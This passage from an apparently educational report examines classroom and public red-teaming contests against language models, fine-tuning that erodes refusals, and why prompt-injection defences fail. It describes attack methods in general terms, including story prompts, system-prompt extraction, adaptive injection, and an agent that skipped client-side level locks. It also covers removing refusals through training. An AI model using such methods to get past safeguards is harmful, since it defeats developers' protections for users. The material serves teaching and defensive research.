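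Mink tested students' knowledge and security awareness before and after the courses. He also set a practical final test, counting the security holes students found and looking at how they approached the task. The results favoured the attack course, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Mink concluded that he would have to repeat the study to collect more data. The abstract of a later conference paper, *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010), reports the tendency without that caveat, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

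A result that misses significance is compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit or even a small disadvantage, so it doesn't prove that the two approaches are equally good. Mink's design is still far more informative than a survey of one class. Both courses were new and practical, and students in both had the attention of researchers, so those advantages can't explain a difference between the two groups.

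He compared attacking with defending, and both groups did practical work, whereas many instructors teaching about language models have to choose between an attack exercise and a lecture or reading. Results from computer security also may not carry over to language models. To break into a network service, a student usually has to learn something about how it works. A student may be able to jailbreak a chatbot just by rephrasing the request repeatedly.

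*Why You Should Start with the Offense*, a 2019 paper on cybersecurity teaching, assesses attack and defence against several frameworks and finds that they teach the same core concepts. It then argues that attack is the better way to teach them because of how the two approaches affect the learner. Since the content is the same, any benefit must come from something like attention or motivation. Novelty can raise both for a while, so a fair test would have to measure the benefit again after the novelty has worn off.

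### How to isolate the effect of attacking

A good comparison would divide students at random within one course. *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026) shows that this is practical. The researchers wanted to know whether students understand security flaws better in their own code or in textbook examples. They randomly assigned students in two undergraduate courses to groups and had the instructor send each student an individual link to a web activity. They analyzed data from 71 students. The outcomes were again survey answers, so the study is a better model for assigning students to groups than for measuring what they learned.

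A study with language models could start by giving every student the same test and short lesson. Half of the students, chosen at random, would then spend an hour trying to get a code word out of a chatbot. Each of the others would spend an hour reading the complete log of one attacker's session, including the failed attempts. Everyone would explain in writing which attempts worked and why. Each reader would see the same prompts and replies as the attacker they were paired with, but only the attacker would decide what to try next. Readers would have to start later than attackers, so each group should take its next test the same number of days after its own session.

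The effect of attacking is then the difference between two gains:

effect of attacking = (attackers' later score − earlier score) − (readers' later score − earlier score)

Suppose the attackers' average rises from 40 to 75 points and the readers' from 40 to 70. A report on the attackers alone would show a gain of 35 points. Both groups gained 30 points from the lesson, the logs, the written explanation and anything else they had in common, so attacking accounts for the other 5. A third group that read an ordinary article about attacks would show whether the detailed log helped.

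A test that only asked students to attack another chatbot would favour those who had just practised attacking. A fairer test would also ask students to predict which unfamiliar attacks will succeed and to repair a weak system prompt. Staff could score each repaired prompt by trying new attacks and ordinary questions on it. Whoever marks the explanations shouldn't know which group a student was in.

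Logs from Tensor Trust, the online game described earlier, let researchers measure how players repair their defences without asking how confident they feel. *What Victims Take Away* examines what players did after an attack had broken their defence. When players returned within a week, they changed it in 78% of cases. Attacks similar to the successful one then worked less often, by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. The break-ins weren't randomly assigned, so these figures can't prove that being attacked made players better at defence, but they do record what players did, which the class reports do not.

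The same logs are a reason to take the reading group seriously. The game showed players the full text of every attack against them, and within a week they had used 10.0% of the successful ones against someone else. They used 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but had never been used against them. Most of the reuse came from players who were already attacking, so a log may be more useful to students with some experience than to beginners. A study could check this by recording which students had attacked a model before.

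Students should take a new version of the test about three months later. If the attackers no longer score higher than the readers, the exercise may have done little more than make one week more engaging. After this test, the readers could try attacking too, so that nobody misses out.

Such a study needs more students than most of these classes have. It would need about 64 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread. Splitting Wilson's class in two would leave eight students in each group, and the study could then reliably detect only a difference of about one and a half standard deviations, a very large effect for a teaching method. Several small classes could run the same exercise and combine their results. The Virginia Tech course, with 244 consenting students, would have been large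 enough by itself.

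## Class games and open competitions with recorded attacks

Surveys and reflections record how students felt about attacking a model. Code-word games and online contests also record what players typed and whether it worked, and some have logged hundreds of thousands of attempts. These logs are good evidence about the attacks but much weaker evidence about the people who made them.

### The Madras tournament

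The 785 students in the IIT Madras code-word game of November 2025 knew in advance that staff would add a sentence giving the code word to the end of each defence. Their assignment sheet, *Project* (2025), also listed the other rules: students would earn a point whenever their defence held or their attack worked, the code words would be random, and staff might use several models. According to *The Command Paradox*, an analysis of the results, the tournament used only one code word, "placebo", and one small model, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano.

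The tournament ran 730 defences against 732 attacks, for a total of 534,360 pairings, and the model revealed the code word in 17,549 of them. There were fewer than 785 defences and attacks because 86 students shared 31 defences and 83 shared 30 attacks. Counting each shared text once gives the totals of 730 and 732.

share of pairings breached = 17,549 / 534,360 = 3.3%

Defences therefore won about 97% of the time, which sounds safe. But each of them faced 732 attacks:

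average breaches per defence = 3.3% × 732 = about 24

The 3.3% is the chance that a randomly chosen attack beats a randomly chosen defence. At that rate, an average defence leaked its secret to 24 of the 732 attacks, and one leak is enough to lose the secret. A real attacker would pick the best attack available, which in this game broke 443 defences, or 61%, 18 times the average. So at least that share of the defences leaked at least once, and an attacker who could try several attacks would break more.

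The breaches were very unevenly distributed. The worst defence, which told the model to list only anagrams, was breached by 67.1% of the attacks, or about 491. Three others, which told the model to write French haiku, convert to a five-digit number and reply in a data format respectively, were each breached by between 38% and 45%. If each of the four was a single prompt, they make up 0.5% of the defences but account for about 8% of all breaches. The attacks were just as uneven, with the 15 most successful, 2% of the total, producing a quarter of the breaches.

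The number of defences that never leaked is less clear. *The Command Paradox* refers to ten with perfect records, then lists fifteen, and later counts 206 students with perfect defences, which another sentence describes as "perfect or near-perfect". The best attack's record means that at most 287 never leaked, so between 443 and 715 of the 730 defences gave up the word at least once. A perfect record shows only that a defence survived one run of each attack, and a model can answer the same prompt differently the next time.

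Most of the perfect defences told the model to give one fixed reply to everything, such as "HALT". This was a sensible way to win, since the assignment sheet doesn't mention an entry condition like Tensor Trust's. Two groups of defences that asked the model to stay helpful leaked 8.6% and 12.1% of the time, or roughly 63 and 89 breaches each. The overall rate of 3.3% therefore understates how often the kind of defence a developer could put into an application leaked.

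The scoring also distinguished poorly between students. A student with an average defence and an average attack would win about 97% of one set of games and 3% of the other, for a combined 50%. Nearly 60% of the students finished between 40% and 50%. A student who copied a fixed-reply defence and wrote an attack that never worked would also have scored 50%.

### Commands, stories and copying

*The Command Paradox* takes its title from the claim that gentle prompts work better than commanding ones for both attack and defence. Its own results contradict this for defences. The introduction says that defences with many commands leaked 38% more than those with few, but the results give leak rates of 2.5% for defences with at least three commands and 3.9% for the rest. The paper acknowledges the conflict and makes a narrower claim, that commands to give a fixed reply work while commands not to reveal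 something often fail. This fits the examples, but it concerns what a defence asks for and has little to do with its tone.

Attacks with many commands reportedly succeeded 1.8% of the time, against 3.3% for attacks with few. The overall success rate was also 3.3%, so the first group must have been tiny, about 30 attacks at most. The gap could easily be due to chance, because 15 of the 732 prompts made a quarter of the breaches, and a random group of 30 will often score well below average simply by including none of those 15.

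A category labelled "polite request / narrative" did far better, at 19.4%, but it combines polite requests with requests for stories. The winning attack asked for a short story with the secret phrase at the end, and was worded as an order without "please". Of the 15 best attacks, four asked for a story, while eight told the model to output the word, complete a sentence with it or begin the reply with it. One order to respond with the code word and nothing else worked 30.7% of the time. Several of the others exploited the format published in the assignment sheet. For example, some asked for the last word of the system prompt, where the staff had put the secret.

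Storytelling was a good idea in this game, but there's no sign that politeness was. Since the students chose both what to ask and how to ask it, we can't use the logs to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the request. To test the wording fairly, researchers could write a gentle and a commanding version of 100 of the attacks, keeping the request the same and the length similar, and run both versions against all the defences. That would take 146,000 runs, about a quarter as many as the original tournament.

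*The Command Paradox* concludes that copying more than doubled students' success, but its evidence has a similar weakness. Attacks that more than one student submitted succeeded 7.6% of the time, against 3.1% for the others. These figures compare 30 shared texts with 702 unshared ones, and they would look the same if students had passed on prompts that already worked. They don't show what the copiers would have written on their own. Some may not have copied from classmates at all, since two students can find the same well-known attack online or get it from the same chatbot.

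Shared defences held 97.3% of the time and the others 96.7%. The analysis reports this difference as highly significant, apparently because it counts every pairing as separate evidence. But there were only 31 shared defences, and their advantage would have disappeared if one of them had leaked to 20% of attacks instead of none.

Copying also can't explain why 598 students submitted on the last day, as *The Command Paradox* suggests. Only 114 students had either prompt in common with another student. The true number of copiers could be higher, because a student who changed a word or two would count as original. Two of the 15 best attacks look identical in print, and they broke 33.0% and 32.6% of the defences. An earlier project in the same course could catch such near-copies. According to *When and how to copy assignments*, students could copy code freely, but a program compared the meaning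 of their submissions, and those least like anyone else's earned up to eight bonus marks.

### Older contests

Public contests that began in 2023 show the same gap between the average attempt and the eventual outcome. HackAPrompt offered $37,500 in prizes for making a model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. More than 2,800 people took part, according to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023). Players solved nine of the ten challenges within days, though the organisers had believed all ten were robust. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis as input.

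In HackAPrompt, players succeeded with 7.7% of the 560,161 prompts they tried in the practice area, but with 83.2% of the 41,596 they submitted for scoring. People practised until a prompt worked and then submitted it, so a published success rate means little unless readers know which attempts it includes. The organisers expected GPT-3 to be the most popular target because it was the default, but players used it least, apparently because the rules gave double points for ChatGPT and a separate prize for the third model, FLAN-T5.

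Tensor Trust players submitted 563,349 attacks and 118,377 defences, though nearly half the attacks were exact repeats. *Tensor Trust* tracks the main strategies over nine weeks and finds that they spread from player to player and then gave way to new ones. Players began by asking directly, moved to a role-play about a talking door, and then switched to adding a rare string that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't repeat properly and that often made it ignore its instructions. A player could copy the string from an attacker and win without knowing why it worked.

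In the 2024 SaTML contest, defenders could use a filter written in code and a second model to check replies, as well as a system prompt. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* reports that the organisers tested whether each defended model could still do ordinary tasks, and accepted only 44 of 72 defences. Attackers broke all 44 at least once, though only 4% of their 137,063 chats succeeded. The average defence faced about 3,100 chats, more than four times as many attacks as each Madras defence, and the attackers could read the replies and adjust.

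Attackers could also send several messages in one chat, which the Madras students couldn't. About 3% of SaTML chats with a single message succeeded, compared with 11% of those with four to seven messages, judging from the published shares. Longer chats may work better, but attackers are also more likely to keep going when the first replies look promising.

Two of SaTML's three winning defence teams were also among the three winning attack teams. This counts against a conclusion in *The Command Paradox* that skill in defence doesn't carry over to attack. The Madras evidence for that conclusion is that many students had a near-perfect defence and a poor attack, but one would expect this when students can copy a fixed-reply defence in a few seconds.

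Crucible, a free platform run by the security company Dreadnode, is a more recent example. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Fewer than 2% of the attempts succeeded, but users solved every challenge at least once.

| Contest | Attempts | Share that succeeded | Targets beaten at least once |
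|---|---|---|---|
| Madras game, in *The Command Paradox* | 534,360 pairings | 3.3% | At least 443 of 730 defences |
| SaTML 2024 | 137,063 chats | 4.0% | 44 of 44 defences |
| HackAPrompt practice area | 560,161 prompts | 7.7% | 9 of 10 challenges |
| Crucible | 214,271 attempts | 2.0% | 30 of 30 challenges |

The middle column doesn't rank the targets by safety. A quarter of the attempts on Crucible went to one very hard challenge that only 14 people solved, which lowered its overall rate. The targets were also mostly small or old. HackAPrompt, Tensor Trust and SaTML used models from 2023 or earlier, and the Madras staff chose a small model and set it to minimal reasoning. These results are a poor guide to how often the same attacks would work on a leading model today.

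Most of the players were volunteers, and a few of them made a large share of the recorded attempts. One Crucible user made 37,698 attempts, almost 18% of the total, while the median user made 18. About 41% of users never solved anything. At Madras a whole class took part, which makes the game more useful for judging what ordinary students can do, although the students were all studying data science. Other organisers have recruited beyond the usual enthusiasts. Community-college students joined a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON security conference in 2023. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists more than 80 experts for a 2026 challenge on data leaks. They come from 14 institutes, including IIT Madras, and their fields include linguistics and sociology.

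### Typing attacks or programming them

Mulla and colleagues compared people who typed their attacks with people who wrote programs to send them, counting each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved 69.5% of the cases in which they used any automation and 47.6% of those they did entirely by hand. They used automation in only about 5% of cases.

Differences in the mix of challenges each group attacked don't seem to explain the gap, although the researchers point out that harder challenges attract more automation. Weighting the manual success rate for each challenge in their table by how much people used automation on it gives an expected rate of about 48%, almost the same as the actual manual rate.

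The number of attempts is a more likely explanation. Mulla and colleagues say that automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. The automated average can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then total about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset contains. If the manual average is correct, the automated sessions averaged about 72 attempts, which still gave them nine times as many chances to succeed.

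The researchers' method of sorting sessions adds to the problem. They had no record of who used a program, so they first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and language models to sort others. Somebody who sent three messages and lost interest counts as a manual failure. People who can write an attack program probably also know more about security. The study is good evidence that persistent, technically able users solve more challenges, but it doesn't show that a student who automates the same attack will learn more, or even do better with the same number of tries.

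Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues caution that this comparison is biased because people don't write programs for challenges they can beat by hand in two minutes. Dreadnode owns the platform and so has an interest in the subject, but the researchers are fairly open about these biases.

### University teams and the new Arena

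In Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, every attacker is a program rather than a person typing prompts. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, by Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, describes the 2025 security track, in which ten university teams competed. Five built bots that attacked coding assistants, and five built the assistants, all starting from the same model with 8 billion parameters. In each tournament, every bot held 200 conversations with every assistant, for a total of 5,000. Each conversation had up to five messages from each side.

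The scoring addressed two weaknesses of the simpler games. Organisers reduced an assistant's score if it became less useful than the original model, so refusing everything was a losing strategy. They also reduced an attacking bot's score if its successful attacks were too similar, which kept a team from finding one weakness and exploiting it 200 times. From the second tournament on, the attackers got 200 unscored conversations with each opponent to look for weaknesses, but nobody could adjust the bots by hand before the scored round.

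The success label is less satisfactory. When a request was clearly malicious, any code in the reply counted as a successful attack, even if the code was harmless. This rule makes sense for running a tournament. Sahai and colleagues adopted it because checking every piece of code by hand is slow and prone to error.

Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest in which players wrote emails intended to take control of an assistant that read them. Players had the further advantage of knowing which defence they faced each time. This is a harder and fairer test of a defence than the Madras game, where each student had to write one attack for 730 unseen prompts.

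Gray Swan, a company that tests models for leading AI developers, relaunched its public contest site, Arena, on 20 October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the first competition offers $300,000 from sponsors including Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The targets are now agents, systems that browse the web and take actions for a user. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or forum post and tries to get the agent to follow them. A person has to supervise each agent, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores one that starts doing things it shouldn't.

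Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that when the site opened in September 2024, players could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. The most successful player was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models have since become harder to fool, attacks take more technical skill to set up, and Fredrikson says fewer people are able and willing to do it. The new site has beginner challenges and training certificates. He thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become "pretty competent" without years of experience, but he needs new players and gave no figures on how beginners progress.

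### What players are told to look for

Written instructions steer players, as do contest rules such as HackAPrompt's double points. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and automated methods and found instructions that ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. They then tested the effect of such differences, using language models in place of human red-teamers.

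Researchers took the instructions from five real exercises for people and had a model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version, sent them to five targets, and revised them in response to each target's replies. Another model judged the results of the 22,500 attacks.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined harm, at 15.1% compared with 18.7%. Every version of an original set of instructions kept its examples and definitions, so both comparisons depend on differences among just five originals. Judging by the rates, only two of the five had examples and two had definitions, and those originals differed in many other ways. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this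 limitation. They found the same pattern with a stronger attacking model, but the limitation remains if that experiment used the same five originals.

The evidence on the kind of harm and the level of detail is better, since the researchers varied these on purpose. Changing the kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, slightly less than the 1.31 for changing the target model. From a starting rate of 17%, those factors would give about 20% and 21%. More detail raised the success rate for one kind of harm and lowered it for the other two. On the most heavily guarded target, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, while those aimed at one specific, severe harm succeeded 5.3% of the time.

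The experiment used no human attackers, and students may respond to instructions quite differently from a model. Still, it gives instructors a reason to keep the assignment sheet with the results. If one class gets examples and the next doesn't, a change in the success rate may be due to the examples rather than to the students or the model. A class told to look for one kind of harm also can't conclude that a model is free of the others.

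### When an AI system plays

Contests measure skill only roughly, and AI help makes them less accurate. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary hacking contests rather than games against chatbots. The researchers, who run a university's competition programme, asked the organisers of a beginners' event about their AI policy, and the organisers said they didn't need one. Afterwards, the researchers ran an agent that solved twenty of the event's challenges in under ten minutes.

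Macaulay and colleagues also interviewed three experienced players and organisers. One player had meant to learn cryptography but decided he didn't need to because a model could do the challenges. Another had helped at an event for younger people where the organisers supplied a deliberately limited model. Many teams tried to get it to solve the problems, failed, and gave up instead of attempting the challenges themselves. Three interviews are too few to show how common this is. The paper also describes a newer player who got past an unfamiliar obstacle because an assistant explained what kind of problem it was. The assistant didn't give the player the flag, so the player still had work to do.

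Macaulay and colleagues argue that organisers should decide what a contest is for before deciding whether to allow AI. Amazon's challenge is for building attack programs, so it tests skill at automation. The Madras game was coursework, and its purpose is less obvious. A student could have done well by asking a chatbot for both prompts and pasting them into the form, and the log would look the same as if the student had spent a week on them.

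Agents can also play prompt games from start to finish. *PyConf Hyderabad 2026* describes one that entered a game in which players work out the hidden instructions of three AI characters. The agent found that the site locked the later levels only in the browser, so it could reach them all at once. It then asked each character for its instructions, and all three revealed them. The agent didn't score because the server returned an error every time it tried to submit an answer.

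An oral exam can reveal whether a student understands a winning prompt. The Madras project included one, which a language model conducted by voice, but according to the assignment sheet it covered the design of the students' code. The exam could easily have included questions about why the student expected a prompt to work and what kind of defence would stop it.

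## Exercises that train refusals away

Games and contests don't change the model, but students who fine-tune a model can weaken its refusals, even if the training data contains nothing harmful.

### Why new training weakens old refusals

A model's parameters are a very long list of numbers, and training adjusts them in small steps. At each step the software compares the model's output with an example and works out how the error would change if each number moved slightly:

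new parameters = old parameters − step size × slope of the error on the new examples

Developers teach refusal in broadly the same way, so it is stored in the same numbers as grammar, arithmetic and everything else the model has learned. The formula measures error only on the new examples. If none of them contains a refusal, a change that makes the model worse at refusing does not increase the error, so later steps will not correct it.

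Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on common, harmless data could erode a model's safeguards, though less than harmful data did. In a policy brief on that work, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) points out that closed models are affected as well as open-weight ones. A company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model on its own servers takes on some of the same risk, even though the customers never see the parameters.

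### How much refusal a model loses

Later experiments measured general ability alongside refusal. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two open-weight models on ordinary questions and answers, with no harmful content and no refusals. They trained each model twice, once with no limits on what could change and once with a method that restricts the changes. A chat model then judged the models' replies to a set of harmful requests.

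| Model and training | Harmful requests answered | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), before | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, unrestricted | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 100 examples, restricted | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, unrestricted | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 5,000 examples, restricted | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), before | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| 100 examples, unrestricted | 63.6% | 69.7% |
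| 100 examples, restricted | 4.5% | 74.2% |

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which is fair for Qwen but understates the loss for Llama. The knowledge test has four choices per question, so guessing scores 25%, and Llama lost almost a third of its margin above that. After 5,000 examples, it scored barely better than guessing.

Guo and colleagues also gave Llama extra refusal training first, until it answered none of the harmful requests. After training on the same 100 ordinary examples, a version given 256 extra refusal examples answered 85.7% of the requests, more than the model without the extra training. A version given about 10,000 extra refusal examples answered 59.6%. A perfect refusal score is therefore a poor predictor of how well refusals will survive further training.

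In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) blame much of the damage on poor training choices and think it is largely avoidable. Better choices cut unsafe replies from 16% to about 5% while keeping the model about as useful, and continually averaging the new parameters with earlier ones cut them to about 3%. One of their three harmless training sets caused almost no loss of refusals even without these changes. They counted unsafe replies by searching for refusal phrases and used different models and requests from Guo and colleagues, so the 16% and the 75% aren't comparable. The restricted runs in the table partly support their view, since the protection was nearly complete after 100 examples but much weaker for Llama after 5,000. Fine-tuning commonly weakens refusals, but the extent depends heavily on how the model is trained.

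A developer who checks only the task score may not notice the loss of refusals. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds that with longer training, accuracy on the new task usually keeps rising while more attacks on the model succeed. The effect was milder when the training data was maths or code than when it was harmful.

### Whether the refusals are gone

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as forgetting, in which a network trained on a new task gets worse at an old one. Guo and colleagues argue that the model still detects harmful requests, but that this detection no longer triggers a refusal. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* similarly concludes that safety behaviour shifts within the model rather than being erased.

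The best evidence for this view is how easily refusal comes back. After the 100-example training, ten safety examples reduced the share of harmful requests answered to zero. Starting the reply with an apology, without any retraining, reduced it from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. But ten examples might also teach refusal to a model that had never learned it, which would make the quick recovery weaker evidence.

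Another of their tests is less informative than it looks. They copied the last layer's internal state from the original model into the altered one and recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. The model uses that state to choose its next word, so copying it almost guarantees the original choice, wherever in the model the damage occurred.

### A lab with a harmless rule

A class can see all of this without altering a real safeguard. Students take a small open-weight model and train it to decline questions about cheese. Then they train it on something unrelated, such as questions about travel and history with answers written by people. They send the model the same test prompts before and after each stage, none of which appear in the training data. The numbers below are invented, and each is out of 100.

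| Copy of the model | Cheese questions refused | Other food questions refused | General questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| After learning the rule | 95 | 3 | 61 |
| After unrelated training | 40 | 1 | 59 |
| Control | 90 | 3 | 61 |

The middle column is needed because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on cheese. The last column shows whether the model lost the rule or stopped working properly.

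Refusals fell by 55 points. Since students used the same prompts both times, they can estimate the uncertainty from the prompts whose result changed:

margin = 1.96 × √(L + G − (L − G)² / n) / n

Here L is the number of prompts the model refused only before the unrelated training, G is the number it refused only afterwards, and n is the total number of prompts. If L is 55 and G is 0, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the fall is between 45 and 65 points with 95% confidence.

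That margin covers only the choice of prompts, but training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated each training run five times, changing only the random starting number. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one starting number and 82% with another. A class should therefore repeat the unrelated training too. If five groups ended up with 40, 31, 52, 44 and 38 refusals, the class should report an average of 41 and a range of 31 to 52.

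The control is also adapted from Fraser and colleagues. Another copy of the rule-trained model gets the same travel and history questions and the same amount of training, but the answers are ones the model wrote itself. In the invented results it still refuses 90 cheese questions:

fall due to the new answers = (95 − 40) − (95 − 90) = 50 points

Without the control, which trains the model on its own answers, students couldn't tell whether the new answers caused the fall or whether any run of the training software would have. In the real experiment, the control did far less damage than training on human answers. But a model has little to learn from its own answers, so the control doesn't show whether the subject matter or the style of the human answers caused the damage.

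Fraser and colleagues describe the two open models in that experiment as instruction-tuned, but the links in their paper lead to files without the "Instruct" label that both developers put on instruction-tuned versions. If they used those files, the models had few trained refusals to remove. Students should check that a model refuses before they try to train its refusals away.

In a last stage, students could try to restore the rule with ten examples of refusing requests about cheese. They should give the same ten examples to an untouched copy of the original model. If only the first copy starts refusing again, that is decent evidence that the rule survived in some form.

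Students can't learn from the lab how long a developer's safeguards would last. A rule trained into a model in an afternoon is probably shallower than the refusals a large company trains, and the results with 256 and 10,000 extra examples suggest that the amount of training matters.

### Courses that assign fine-tuning

The closest published assignment is one that students had to complete to apply to Barak's AI safety course at Harvard. His *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) asks them to replicate a variant of "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer starts behaving badly on unrelated questions. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, who took the course, say they replicated *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. That paper reports misaligned replies 40% of the time, compared with 6% in earlier work, and finds the effect in models with only half a billion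 parameters. The exercise is related to refusal removal, but students measure how a model behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

Applicants paid for the computing and could claim back up to $40. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, writes in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that the later budgets were about $50 per group for a midterm replication of a published result and $500 per final project, though most students spent much less. He likes replications because they take real work and are easy to check, and he adds a required extension so that students can't just run a coding agent on the original code.

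Harvard students also did harmless versions of these exercises. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) lists an experiment for the first class in which students fine-tune a model on the output of one with a "good persona" and test it on other data. A final project on Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) page studied how one model can pick up another's hidden trait, such as liking owls, from lists of numbers.

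Companies pay for some of the computing elsewhere. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker grants provide $250 in credit per student for courses that use its fine-tuning service. The instructors of UC San Diego's generative AI safety course thank the company for access, and Duke has a grant for a course on language processing. The grants pay for fine-tuning of any kind, so they aren't evidence that students removed refusals.

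For homework, students at Wellesley College test small models on maths problems and then fine-tune one on more of them. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning on maths substantially weakened refusals in both models tested. The homework could become an exercise on refusals if students also sent the model a list of questions about cheese, or mildly inappropriate ones, before and after fine-tuning.

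A commercial model on its vendor's servers is a poor choice for such a lab. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's interface, at $17 or $38 a run, the model became less likely to fulfil unsafe requests. They infer that OpenAI had added safeguards, which would hide the effect students are meant to measure. OpenAI also flagged their account because of the test questions, and they had to drop ten of the questions.

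### Whether to remove real refusals

The main argument for the real exercise is that it shows what releasing a model's weights means. A developer can repair a chat service overnight but can't recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded, and a student who has removed the refusals from one is unlikely to forget that. The exercise also has research value. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* calls fine-tuning a "natural stress test" because it can separate abilities a model lacks from those it merely withholds. The company, which releases open-weight models itself, says of safeguards that ordinary training may "inadvertently wash them out", and it lists how to make them last as an open research question. Researchers can't study that question with the cheese exercise alone.

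The argument against these exercises is that every student ends up with a model that will help with almost anything it can. A class of 70 could produce 70 such models, on laptops and in cloud accounts that the instructor doesn't control. Defenders can reply that small models have little knowledge and that anyone determined enough could remove a model's refusals at home. Both points are reasonable, but they also make the exercise less necessary, because students learn little about dangerous models from a small one with its refusals removed.

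An instructor can also use the cheese model to show, harmlessly, that a model can't be recalled once it has been handed out. The instructor distributes the model, announces a flaw in it and publishes a corrected version, but the students still have the old one. The cheese model is enough for most courses, and the real exercise belongs in supervised research where someone needs the answer.

### Keeping and deleting altered models

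If a course removes real refusals, the safest arrangement is for students never to have a copy of the altered model. They can submit training jobs to a university server and prompt the model through named accounts. The server can block downloads and log who uses the model. On a rented service, the instructor should first check whether students can export the weights and whether deleting a model from the account also deletes the provider's copy.

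Deleting an altered model means finding every copy. Training software often saves a copy at every stage, and Fraser and colleagues' experiments produced 150 saved versions. Some methods save only a small file of changes, but anyone can combine it with the public model to rebuild the altered one, so that file needs the same protection as a full copy. Backups and synchronised notebooks may hold more copies. One named person should delete them all by a fixed date, while the class keeps the scores and the harmless test prompts. Any harmful training text needs its own storage rules.

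Actual practice is less strict than this. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* (2025), another replication of the work behind Harvard's homework, released four fine-tuned models for anyone to download, along with a set of dangerous medical diagnoses that its makers label potentially harmful. Further training had returned the misaligned models to their original levels of alignment, but anyone who downloads a model can train it to be misaligned again.

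At Harvard, 274 people filled in the interest form and about 70 took the course, so people who never joined may also have made a misaligned model. The deadline was 4 August, more than six weeks before the lecture that covered securing weights. Barak's announcement doesn't include instructions for what applicants should do with their models afterwards, though their separate instructions may have.

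Funders don't always set rules for storing or deleting altered models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) require written approval before researchers publish work that uses the company's materials, but contain no such rules. Separate terms govern the company's service.

These controls mostly prevent carelessness. Even with a deletion date, a student who has done the training once can download the original model and do it again.

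## Why safeguards are hard to make robust

Most students attack a model using only text, without changing its parameters. Four common explanations for their successes are that the model processes instructions and data as one stream, that training it to be helpful can work against training it to refuse, that the defender has to stop every attempt, and that filters strict enough to do so also block legitimate users. Each explanation has evidence behind it, but a single successful attack rarely shows which one was responsible.

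### One stream of text

A language model receives the developer's rules and the user's message as one text, with no equivalent of the separation a database can make between commands and data. In a database, the programmer can write a command in advance and leave a gap for the user's input, which the database treats as data even if it looks like another command.

Developers have tried to mark the boundary more clearly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested two such defences against prompt injection. Spotlighting puts special markers around trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of attacks had a success rate as low as 1%, but when a search program adapted the attacks to the defence, they succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One common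 kind of attack presented the attacker's task as a step that the model had to complete before the user's task, so repeating the user's request didn't help.

Training a model to keep instructions separate from data didn't solve the problem either. Researchers beat one such method, StruQ, in every case they tried, mostly by imitating the developer's own instructions. This suggests the model had learned to recognise trusted instructions partly by how they look, which an attacker can copy.

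The single stream doesn't explain most jailbreaks, because a student who asks a chat model outright for something forbidden isn't hiding instructions in data. It also doesn't mean that every injection must succeed. People read instructions and quotations on the same page and usually tell them apart, and better training might make a model's mistakes rarer, but it wouldn't provide the database's guarantee. A developer who needs a guarantee has to put the limit outside the model, as in the Portland State exercise, where the assistant could run only one kind of lookup.

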